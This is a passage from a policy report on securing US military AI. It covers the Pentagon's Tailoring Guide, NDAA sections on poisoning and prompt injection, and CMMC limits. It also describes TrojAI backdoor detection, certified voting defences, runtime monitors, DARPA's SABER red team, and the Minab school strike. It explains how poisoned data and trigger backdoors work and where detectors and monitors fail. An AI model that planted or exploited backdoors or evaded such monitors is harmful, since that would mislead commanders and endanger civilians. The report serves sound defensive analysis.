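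Public lists of vulnerabilities don't fill this gap. An entry usually describes a flaw in a particular version of a product, so that its users can install the fix. A backdoor in one contractor's classifier would have no entry until somebody found it, and fixing it might require training a new model.

### The Pentagon's Tailoring Guide

The Pentagon has tried to adapt its framework to AI without replacing it. Its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) lists threats at each stage of a system's life and matches them with existing controls. It takes the threats mainly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the research organisation MITRE. The guide's second version, from July 2025, added controls for assessing the models.

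The guide is advisory, and each part of the Pentagon may apply it as it sees fit. It also isn't retroactive. Maven was already running when the first version appeared in July 2024, so the guide applies to it mainly during upgrades and the annual review of controls.

It divides an AI system into two layers. The infrastructure (the servers, storage and network that host the model) goes through the full framework and needs an authorisation to operate. A team assesses the model without taking it through the full framework or requiring a separate authorisation, and adds the findings to the infrastructure's file. These include where the model came from, how its developers trained it, and the results of scans and tests. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation, though the authorising official can demand one and should if the risk has changed.

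This arrangement suits a department that wants new models within 30 days of release, but it also lets a platform replace the model that reads its documents or recognises its targets while keeping the approval it received with the old one. Assurance that the new model is secure then depends almost entirely on the assessment of that model, and the Tailoring Guide acknowledges that no general rule determines how much evidence is enough.

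#### Poisoning and evasion

The guide distinguishes three kinds of poisoning: adding bad examples, changing existing examples or labels, and corrupting the learning process itself. It warns that the resulting weakness may be hard to detect. Its main remedies are to secure the training environment, with controls on accounts and configuration, and to check that developers train the model on the right data. These are good defenses against an intruder who breaks into the training environment.

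The guide acknowledges that developers can also obtain poisoned material from outside, and it advises organisations to identify trustworthy sources and vendors. But a trustworthy model company may still have trained its model on text from millions of strangers, and vetting the company does little to establish whether those strangers can be trusted.

Standard cybersecurity controls are of limited use against evasion attacks. For deployed systems, the Tailoring Guide lists evasion with many other threats, including model theft and broken access control, and recommends the same general controls for all of them: configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Monitoring might reveal that a detector has suddenly stopped finding trucks, but the other controls would not prevent a truck with zebra stripes from evading it.

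Input validation, one control for deployed models, would not catch false data that looks valid. In NIST's catalogue, it means checking that an input has the expected form and falls within an acceptable range. That check would reject a latitude of 95 degrees but accept a well-formed coordinate for the wrong building.

The guide's priorities for models in development include audit logs, integrity checks and penetration testing, in which a hired team tries to break in, but its priorities for models in use include none of these. The Pentagon's ordinary baseline of controls still applies to deployed models, so their use may still be logged. The omission is odd, though, because people edit target records and plant documents after deployment.

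#### Who is responsible for a backdoor?

The guide states that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance measurements should inform their decisions. It leaves performance standards to other offices and documents. This division of labour is reasonable for most faults, because a security specialist can judge whether outsiders can reach the server, and a test team can measure how often the classifier confuses trucks with tractors.

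A backdoored model can pass both the security review and the performance test, even when both teams do their jobs properly. The server is uncompromised, the file is correctly signed, and the model's accuracy is normal. Somebody has to be responsible for searching for behaviour that neither review would ordinarily reveal. The guide calls for testing in realistic, contested conditions, which is the right place to look. It also directs teams to specialised scanning tools for AI, but these are limited by the detection methods they use.

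The guide excludes zero trust on the grounds that it protects data whether or not a system uses AI. That is true of data at rest, but less obvious when an assistant reads an enemy's message and then acts with an analyst's permissions, because all the assistant's requests come from an approved account.

Since 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk, a Pentagon instruction on software development has allowed developers of proprietary software to use only AI tools that meet the guide's security requirements and have formal approval. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and record the models and significant datasets they used, much like a component list. If a dataset were later found to be poisoned, developers could use the record to identify which software might be affected. However, the instruction applies to writing software, not to the models that detect launchers in images.

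### Civilian guidance on AI data

NIST took a similar approach in August 2025, when it proposed a set of control overlays for AI. Each would select and adapt controls from NIST's general catalogue for one kind of use, such as a chatbot, an AI agent or a model that makes predictions. The Pentagon adopted the current edition of that catalogue in 2023, so its security teams could apply an overlay without learning a new system. An overlay can also specify what an old control means for a model, for example by requiring hashes for training data as well as for software. The old control's limits still apply, so checking hashes would not detect a picture that was mislabelled before it was hashed.

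In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published guidance on AI data security. It addresses these attacks more directly because it focuses on data. It covers three main areas of risk: the data supply chain, poisoned data, and the gradual drift of live data away from the data a model was trained on. It recommends, among other measures, tracking provenance, signing trusted versions of a dataset and storing data on secure infrastructure.

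One recommendation is that the compilers of a public image collection record a hash of each picture when they first make the list. This would defeat an attack described earlier, in which someone buys a lapsed web address and serves new pictures to everyone who downloads the collection, because the replacement pictures would fail the hash check. Some legitimate pictures would also fail because a site has resized or recompressed them, and the developer would lose those. This ordinary control works against poisoning when the attacker has to change something after the compilers have recorded it, but it would not detect a picture that was false from the start.

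Provenance helps indirectly in the remaining cases. For example, it can show that a single labeller marked all the trucks with crosses. An investigator would then know to check that labeller's work, though provenance doesn't establish whether the labels were true.

### What Congress ordered

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, has two sections on the security of military AI, and the threats they name differ in one important way.

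U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) orders a Pentagon-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. It names model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks, the copying of a model through its answers, "jailbreaks" that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in a model file. It does not name data poisoning. (The Congressional Research Service lists poisoning under this section, but in the text of the act the words appear only in the next one.)

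The omission may matter less than it seems. The list begins with "including", so the Pentagon can add to it, and poisoned data could count as a supply-chain attack. Section 1512 also requires standards to protect AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". This wording gives policy writers ample room to cover poisoning, but one who wants to do the minimum could write a policy on files, prompts and access that looks complete without asking who labelled the training images. It is also unclear whether "unauthorized manipulation" covers a decoy such as a wooden launcher, because building one requires no authorisation.

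The law required the Pentagon to produce the policy within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. A report to Congress, due by 31 August, had to assess current practice, identify gaps in security against AI-specific threats, and cover the risks of unauthorised AI software, including models from countries of concern.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) names data poisoning as a supply chain risk. It orders a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys, and then a change to procurement rules to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover insiders, tampering, theft and continuous monitoring. It is much broader than an ordinary code review because it extends to a model's parameters, the data used to develop it and the software used to test it.

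Three features could weaken it. First, the section sets a deadline only for a progress report, due after 180 days, and none for the framework itself. Second, it directs the Pentagon to prioritize the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest hackers most. That makes sense for preventing theft, but a small vision model with little value to a thief may be a better target for sabotage, because it marks the vehicles in an image. Third, the definition names data used in development but not the data a finished platform receives every day, so a supplier of live ship positions may not be covered.

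Contractors have some protection against excessive demands because the Pentagon, when it writes the requirements, must weigh their security benefit against the harm of slowing AI development. The text includes no method for comparing the two, so people could use the clause to justify light requirements if they accept Hegseth's view that delay is the greater danger, or strict ones if they fear sabotage.

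Section 1533 sets up the team, led by the Chief Digital and AI Office, to write a standard method for assessing models, including their performance, testing and security. This could close the gap between security reviews and performance tests, since one team would look at both. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, welcomes all three sections in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). It warns that insiders or outsiders could poison a model's training data so that a trigger makes it act against its commanders' intentions. It recommends that the Pentagon set acceptable failure rates before testing. Apollo has an interest in more testing of this kind, but the advice is sound, because a bad result is easier to excuse once people are waiting for the model.

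Section 1507 of the act bars the defence secretary from abolishing certain red teams, which attack models in tests, without first giving Congress a certification. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for some purposes. This ban excludes suppliers whom a hostile government could order to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't stop an American company from collecting text that the same government has published on the open web.

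### Can a standard built for secrecy protect integrity?

Congress told the Pentagon to build the section 1513 framework, as far as possible, on existing ones, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors use CMMC to prove that they protect the Pentagon's information. GovCIO Media's *The Latest on DOD's CMMC* (2025), a commercially sponsored guide, says the programme is meant to protect sensitive information across the department's network of contractors. At the middle of CMMC's three levels, assessors check 110 requirements that NIST wrote to keep such information confidential.

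Many of those requirements protect integrity as well. An intruder who can't log in can't copy or relabel the training pictures, and logs record both kinds of action. Contractors have already paid for these measures, so building on them is cheaper and faster than starting again.

Keeping data secret and keeping it accurate require different protections when the data is public. A standard that assigns protection by sensitivity may give very little to a collection of web pictures, even though a classifier trained on the collection learns from every picture in it. A contractor could store the pictures carelessly, fully protect a list of staff telephone numbers, and still satisfy an assessor. Secrecy can even work against accuracy, because fewer people see the data and can notice problems.

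Recovering from a breach of integrity also differs from recovering from a theft, which leaves the owner with the original. After an alteration, the owner needs an older copy known to be good and a way to tell when the alteration happened.

An integrity requirement could be as simple as having a separate team relabel 500 pictures chosen at random. In the earlier example of an infiltrated labelling firm, nearly 600 false labels remained in a set of 100,000 after a majority vote of three labellers. The team's chance of finding at least one of them would be 1 − 0.994^500, or about 95%. But if honest labellers also get 1% of pictures wrong, the sample will contain about five honest mistakes and three deliberate ones, and they'll look alike. To tell them apart, the team would have to check whether mislabelled pictures have a cross on the roof in common, which no requirement about passwords or encryption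 would prompt anyone to do.

CMMC can serve as a foundation for the framework if the Pentagon adds requirements about where data came from and whether it is accurate. Section 1513 permits this, since it calls for "an extension or augmentation" of existing standards. If the Pentagon only applies the existing requirements to a new class of files, contractors will secure those files without checking whether the data in them has been poisoned.

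### Decision support and the fiscal 2027 bill

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so that they work as intended against an enemy who adapts. Such testing would be useful here, but the directive does not cover software that only recommends a target, and the Tailoring Guide's advice to follow the directive does not extend its scope. The directive would therefore require this testing for a missile that chooses its own target but not for Maven, even if a person fires on Maven's advice within minutes.

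A House subcommittee proposed to change this in May 2026. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which is unrelated to section 1513 of the 2026 act, would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. The updated policies would have to address approval, testing, human involvement, audits and rapid retesting. Retesting after each change would be particularly useful on a platform that can receive a new model without a new authorisation.

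The same draft would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House kept such a programme in the version it passed on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Reporting wouldn't stop any of the attacks in the table, but if somebody investigated the reports, a lack of known poisoning cases would be stronger evidence that enemies are not succeeding.

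The Senate committee's bill would standardise and modernise the Risk Management Framework across the services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. It would also set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents. Common rules should make it easier for one service to rely on another's assessment, which saves time but means that a mistake in the assessment can affect more than one service.

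None of this is law yet. The full Senate never passed its own version because Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the conflict with Iran. Staff from the two chambers have been negotiating since September (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a stopgap measure to keep the government open after 11 December. He said the defence bill had come together well enough to pass if it were attached to a larger bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). The negotiators had not yet released the text.

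### Who does the monitoring?

Monitoring rules help only if someone follows them. In October 2026 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's work on "responsible AI". Its findings bear on whether the Pentagon would notice that a model had begun to behave strangely. They do not measure how well anyone defends Maven against an enemy, because responsible AI covers oversight, testing and human judgment as well as security.

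The office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, Military Times reports, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan were still incomplete in April. A working council meant to help parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. They also thought they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

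The GAO also surveyed ten officials, each from a different AI project. The projects covered subjects such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, says that three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet about monitoring. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and even if the GAO had chosen the ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a share across all the projects of about 7% to 65%.

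The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September that they were concerned adoption was moving faster than governance. Under the Tailoring Guide, an authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all if the official documents and justifies the decision.

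## Do defences made for AI systems work?

A correctly signed image of a plywood decoy launcher passes nearly every standard security control, so defenders also need methods that examine the data or the behaviour of the trained model. Several such methods exist, some with excellent laboratory results. But each works against a fairly specific kind of attack, and an enemy who knows which method is in use can often switch to a different kind of attack.

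### Checking data before training

Provenance records let a developer discard everything that came from a bad source and keep the rest. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 labellers, discarding one labeller's work would remove about 1% of the labels. But someone has to suspect the source first, so provenance records have no detection rate. Developers who build on public datasets and other people's models also have many sources to check. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet them all.

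A filter scores each document or picture and discards those that look suspicious. Suppose a filter removes 95% of poisoned documents and 1% of clean ones. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the training set must plant 5,000, and a developer with 10 million clean documents loses 100,000 of them. The extra work could stop an attacker who posts comments by hand, but not one who runs a network of websites.

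How much poisoned data a real filter removes depends on what that data looks like. The standard filters described earlier removed most comments planted on web pages, but another public filtering process let through most of the code from a service that supplies faulty samples to AI companies. Developers can also train a classifier to recognise poisoned examples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) counts this among the defences that work in specific cases but either fail against new attacks or don't suit training in general.

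### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

The Pentagon often receives a model without its training data, so it can test only the model. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in such models. Several teams built detectors, and NIST ran them on collections of clean and backdoored models that the teams could not see.

The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour. For the vehicle classifier, a tester would keep the parameters fixed and gradually adjust a small patch until the model classified as many launchers as possible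 as trucks. If a tiny patch works on nearly every launcher, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew.

In TrojAI's best result, detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on a collection of language models. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. However, the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5. In an earlier round with question-answering models, unreliable backdoors lowered the median score by only a small amount, less than 0.05.

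An enemy might be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor. If a white cross fooled the classifier only 30% of the time, a unit that painted crosses on ten launchers would still hide about three of them.

Finding a trigger doesn't prove sabotage. Models can develop similar weaknesses without tampering, for example by learning to associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows include it. A tester should fix such a weakness whatever its cause, but a government deciding whether to accuse another country would need more evidence.

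The reconstructed trigger may also be hard for a person to recognise. TrojAI researchers entered a 2024 competition with a method that uses an image generator to make these triggers clearer. About 100 people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options. 92% correctly identified a clownfish, but only 5% identified an elephant-skin texture, which is worse than guessing.

#### Removing the backdoor

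A defender who finds a backdoor can try to correct the model instead of replacing it. In one TrojAI test, the best method reduced the trigger's success rate to 7% while the models kept 96% accuracy on ordinary pictures. Simply pruning suspicious parameters left a success rate of 24% and an accuracy of 71%. The better method needed 300 clean reference pictures. In a related test on street-sign classifiers, it left the trigger working 29% of the time when these pictures came from a different subject area, compared with about 18% when they were suitable.

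Even at 7%, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of ten launchers with crosses stayed hidden. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains.

They are more pessimistic about today's largest language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete. The triggers behind the perfect scores were fixed phrases, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. A tester cannot try even all the fixed phrases, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ phrases of five tokens.

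### Training on hostile examples

Developers can prepare a model for evasion attacks by attacking it during training. In the standard method, called adversarial training, a program looks for the small change to each picture that confuses the model most, and then trains the model to answer correctly anyway:

choose f to minimise the average over (x, y) of max loss(f(x + δ), y), for δ in Δ

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ a change to the picture, and Δ the set of changes that the developer wants the model to withstand. If the search for the worst change takes ten steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

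The main weakness is the choice of Δ, because training does not cover changes outside it. Similarly, in the camouflage experiment described earlier, training on artificial camouflage raised the detector's overall score but lowered its score on a covering that was rare in the image generator's training data. An army can exploit this weakness by repainting its trucks every few weeks.

Developers can also overrate a defence by testing it only against weak attacks. GARD, an earlier DARPA programme, built a public testbed and tools to make tests of defences more rigorous. Its manager, Bruce Draper, compared the approach to cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them (Homeland Security News Wire's *Aiding Evaluation of Adversarial AI Defenses*).

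### Guarantees based on a majority vote

A developer can also limit how much damage any single training example can do. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate shares, train one model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a share based only on its content, so adding an example changes only one share and can change at most one vote.

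Suppose a developer trains 101 vehicle classifiers this way. For one picture, 71 vote "launcher" and 30 vote "truck". If a poisoned example changes one vote, "launcher" loses a vote and "truck" gains one, so the margin shrinks by two. The number of poisoned examples that the result is certain to withstand is

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2⌋ = ⌊(71 − 30) ÷ 2⌋ = 20

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. (With an even margin, the tie-breaking rule can reduce ρ by one.) After 20 poisoned examples, "launcher" still wins by at least 51 to 50. With 21, it could lose by 50 to 51. The guarantee holds however cleverly the enemy designs the examples, and even if the enemy knows which share each will enter. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it may remove the example from one share and put it in another.

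Using more models should increase the margin, and so the amount of poison tolerated, but each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training pictures of animals and vehicles. The last column gives the total training time for all the models on a single graphics processor.

| Number of models | Poisoned examples tolerated for half the test pictures | Accuracy without poisoning | Total training time |
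|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | No guarantee for half | 44.52% | 300 minutes |

A single network trained on all the pictures usually scores above 90%, so the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. It also requires more computing after training, because every model must process each new picture. On German traffic signs, which are easier to tell apart, 50 models tolerated 20 poisoned examples and were 89.20% accurate.

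These numbers are small compared with what attackers can plant. Withstanding the 250 documents from the gibberish experiments would take at least 501 models, even if every unpoisoned model voted the same way, and each model would learn from about a five-hundredth of the text. Votes are also harder to count when each model writes its own paragraph than when it answers "launcher" or "truck".

The guarantee is much stronger if the enemy can change only labels, because all the models can then learn general visual features from the full set of pictures, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi's version of this method tolerated 392 false labels on CIFAR-10 for half the test pictures, at 89.02% accuracy. That is about 0.8% of the labels, more than the 0.6% that remained false in the earlier example of an infiltrated labelling firm. Defending against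 false labels looks like the most promising military use of the method, though satellite pictures may be harder to classify than those in CIFAR-10.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. Voting therefore gives no guarantee against a decoy or printed pattern that would fool those models.

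Researchers have since improved the guarantees, but there may be little room for further improvement. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees by using each training example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its unproved conjecture is true and the models learn well from little data.

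Another approach is to calculate how much poisoned data an ordinary model can withstand, without dividing the data. *Exact Certification* does this for standard training, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who can change a few examples as much as they like. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the exact number of false labels needed to change one answer is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models. No known method solves every large case efficiently, so they calculate upper and lower limits instead.

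### Checks while a platform is running

#### Comparing models and sensors

Comparing several sensors works well when the same trick cannot fool them all, as the earlier calculations showed, but comparing language models is less reliable because they share many weaknesses. In the prompt-injection competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on the others too. Suppose three models vote on whether a report mentions civilians, and an injection has already fooled one of them. If it has a 60% chance of fooling each of the others, the majority will be wrong 84% of the time. If that chance were only 3%, the competition's average, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time.

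#### Limiting what a model may do

Restricting a language model's tools doesn't make a prompt injection less likely to succeed, but it reduces the possible harm. If an assistant can draft a change to a target record but not save it, a person can reject the change. The assistant can still leave civilians out of a summary, because that requires no special permission.

Army Cyber Command is introducing AI agents for network operations under limits of this sort. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people check all the agents' work for now, and that the command will allow more independence as the agents prove reliable (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)). This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but months of good work on ordinary tasks provide little evidence about what an agent will do when it encounters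 a backdoor trigger or a well-written prompt injection.

#### Monitoring for unusual outputs

A monitor compares a model's behaviour with what is normal and raises an alarm when the difference is large. Because attacks are rare, most alarms may be false. If five of a platform's 10,000 daily detections are corrupted, a monitor that catches 90% of corrupted detections and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 104 alarms a day, of which only about one in 23 will be real.

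Monitors can also read a model's internal values. TrojAI researchers tested simple monitors of this kind, called linear probes, on language models with backdoors. On the same scale as the detectors, the probes scored 0.998 when the model was trained to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The researchers trained each probe on labelled examples of the backdoor it was meant to detect, which a real defender would not have.

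### SABER and tests outside the laboratory

Like the defences, most attacks have been tested under conditions that favour them. Researchers usually give the attacker full access to the model and precise control over its inputs. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals that opened the SABER programme, treats the published results as an upper bound and leaves open whether attacks would work as well in battle.

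The Pentagon had an established process for testing the cybersecurity of equipment in realistic conditions, but none for testing the security of its AI, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages the SABER programme, which aims to build a red team that can test whether defences work on AI systems the military may field within one to three years. The team is meant to combine physical objects, attacks on models, computer intrusion and electronic warfare.

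The programme has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments that each last a week. In one exercise, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle that crosses rough terrain using cameras, laser and radar sensors, and satellite navigation. In the other, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The drones carry cameras and possibly thermal sensors.

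The red team starts without passwords or copies of the models and has to gain access as an enemy would. DARPA plans to vary how much the team knows, which could show how much an attack depends on inside information. It also promised to test poisoned data pipelines, but it did not promise that the vehicle's developers would train on the poisoned data.

DARPA scores the red team by

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

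where P is the vehicle's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance, T and C are the attack's time and cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. The goal is to raise R by 40% during each exercise. With equal weights, an attack that leaves a vehicle at 80% of its normal speed, with T and C both at 0.5, scores about 1.67. The team could reach the 40% goal by cutting T and C to 0.24 without slowing the vehicle any further. A better score may therefore mean that attacks have become cheaper, which matters to an enemy, but not that they do more damage.

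#### Contractors and timetable

Three main contracts are public, and they total $12.6 million. BAE Systems won $3.9 million in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million the same month (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company.

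DARPA had planned to begin in early November 2025 and finish in 24 months. On that schedule, the ground-vehicle exercise would have run from March to November 2026, and the drone exercise would be starting now. If the 24 months instead began with the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercise will last until February 2027.

No results from SABER were public by early December 2026. Much of the work is secret, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. Secrecy is understandable because a detailed result could help an enemy attack a vehicle that is about to enter service, but it means losing the outside scrutiny that Draper valued in GARD. SABER also excludes work on defences, so even full publication would mainly show which attacks work. The red team will, however, share its findings with the vehicles' developers.

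#### Has anyone demonstrated these attacks in war?

Around the start of its *SABER* programme in 2025, DARPA wrote on the programme page that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", a statement that now needs qualifying.

There is no public record of data poisoning being demonstrated against a military AI system in war. Russia has tried evasion by painting stripes on its trucks and putting tyres on its bombers' wings, but no measurements of the effect have been made public. Ukraine has little reason to reveal that stripes fool its drones, and Russia may not know. Decoys and false navigation signals have been proven in war in Ukraine and the Gulf, but they would also deceive people and equipment that use no AI.

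### How far vehicle tests apply to platforms

Some of SABER's findings should be useful for Maven. Maven's computer-vision models can be attacked with the same kinds of printed patterns and poisoned training images as a drone's, and the red team could use the same methods to break into a data pipeline. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. This criticism applies even more to a platform with well over 100 feeds.

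But a vehicle has only a few sensors, nearly all under one owner's control, and its failures are easy to see. If the red team's pattern works, the vehicle slows down or the drone misses its target. A decision-support platform can accept a false ship position from a commercial company on Monday, combine it with an analyst's note on Wednesday and recommend a strike on Friday, and the recommendation may look normal. The outcome also depends on whether a person accepts the recommendation.

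SABER also leaves out two of the platform's most exposed parts. It does not test language models, so its results will not cover false documents or prompt injection, and it excludes cyberattacks on command-and-control nodes, the systems commanders use to direct their forces.

A comparable test of Maven would need a realistic copy of the platform and a different measure of success. The red team could insert 100 false reports of various kinds and count how many changed the ranked list of targets, how many the software flagged, and how long the unflagged ones remained. Testers would have to repeat this after major changes, since a new data feed or language model could alter the result.

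### Recovering from corruption

Recovery starts with finding the cause, which is difficult because sabotage and ordinary faults can look alike. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office, recommends preparing recovery plans and fallback options, and reviewing significant incidents.

#### Returning to clean data

If someone has altered a target database, its owners can restore a copy made before the alteration, if they still have one. If they keep weekly copies for eight weeks and the intruder changed a record ten weeks ago, every copy contains the false entry. A copy from before the intrusion would lack all the genuine updates made since. At 40 updates a day, going back ten weeks would undo 2,800 of them, and some might record that a military building had become a clinic. With a complete log of the updates, staff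 can restore the old copy and then reapply the changes they trust.

#### Retraining

Restoring poisoned data doesn't repair a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version, and retraining on the same poisoned examples may recreate the backdoor.

Retraining can be quick for small models. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that software from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, can adapt to a new environment in about a day, while earlier self-driving ground vehicles often needed weeks of retraining. The one-day figure is for learning new terrain; after an attack, finding the bad training examples could take much longer than the retraining.

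Dividing the training data among voting models makes retraining faster. Once investigators have found a poisoned picture, the developer needs to retrain only the model that learned from it. In Levine and Feizi's experiment with 50 models, that would take about a minute and a half instead of 75 minutes.

The Pentagon can't retrain a commercial language model from scratch, so it would have to wait for the supplier to do it or switch to another model. Removing Anthropic's products took 213 days. Another switch should be faster now that several suppliers' models run on the classified networks, but users would still have to rebuild and test the applications that depended on the old model.

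#### Working without the platform

A force may have to manage without the platform in the meantime, which is safer than following corrupted advice but slower. In a US Air Force experiment, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The extra options may not be better, but the difference in speed would matter to a unit under attack.

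Having fewer staff makes the problem worse. If Maven failed, a cell of about 20 people would face work that once took more than 2,000, and the rest of those people would not be available to take over. The cell would have to concentrate on a few urgent targets, which it would do better if it had practised.

Switching off only the affected part would keep much more of the platform usable. If one ship-tracking feed is false, analysts can disconnect it and keep the drone video, maps and records. As with a false report, they also have to find anything the platform has stored that relied on the feed.

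## Do people catch wrong outputs before a strike?

The person who approves an operation is the last defence against a false report. Two events in 2026 tested that defence. In Minab, Iran, nobody stopped a strike on a school that an American database still listed as a military building. Elsewhere in the Middle East, officials called off the boarding of a Chinese ship after discovering that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. No public evidence shows that an enemy had corrupted the data in either case, so both are evidence of how reviewers handle ordinary errors rather than errors someone has tried to hide from them.

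### The strike on the school in Minab

Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school on the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present. A preliminary American military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, though the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

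Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, and Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore repeated that figure in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Amnesty International put the toll at 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security gives a toll of at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents.

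The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off from the base and gained three public entrances and a sports field on the asphalt. The school also had an online presence for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency still classified the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that classification to produce the strike coordinates without checking it against recent images.

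One American analyst had noticed the changes. Officials told Bloomberg that the analyst recorded them in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which went on listing the site as an IRGC facility. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials for its investigation, which Free Press Journal summarises. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators saw the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. A person had therefore caught the changes about seven years before the strike, but the finding never reached the people choosing targets.

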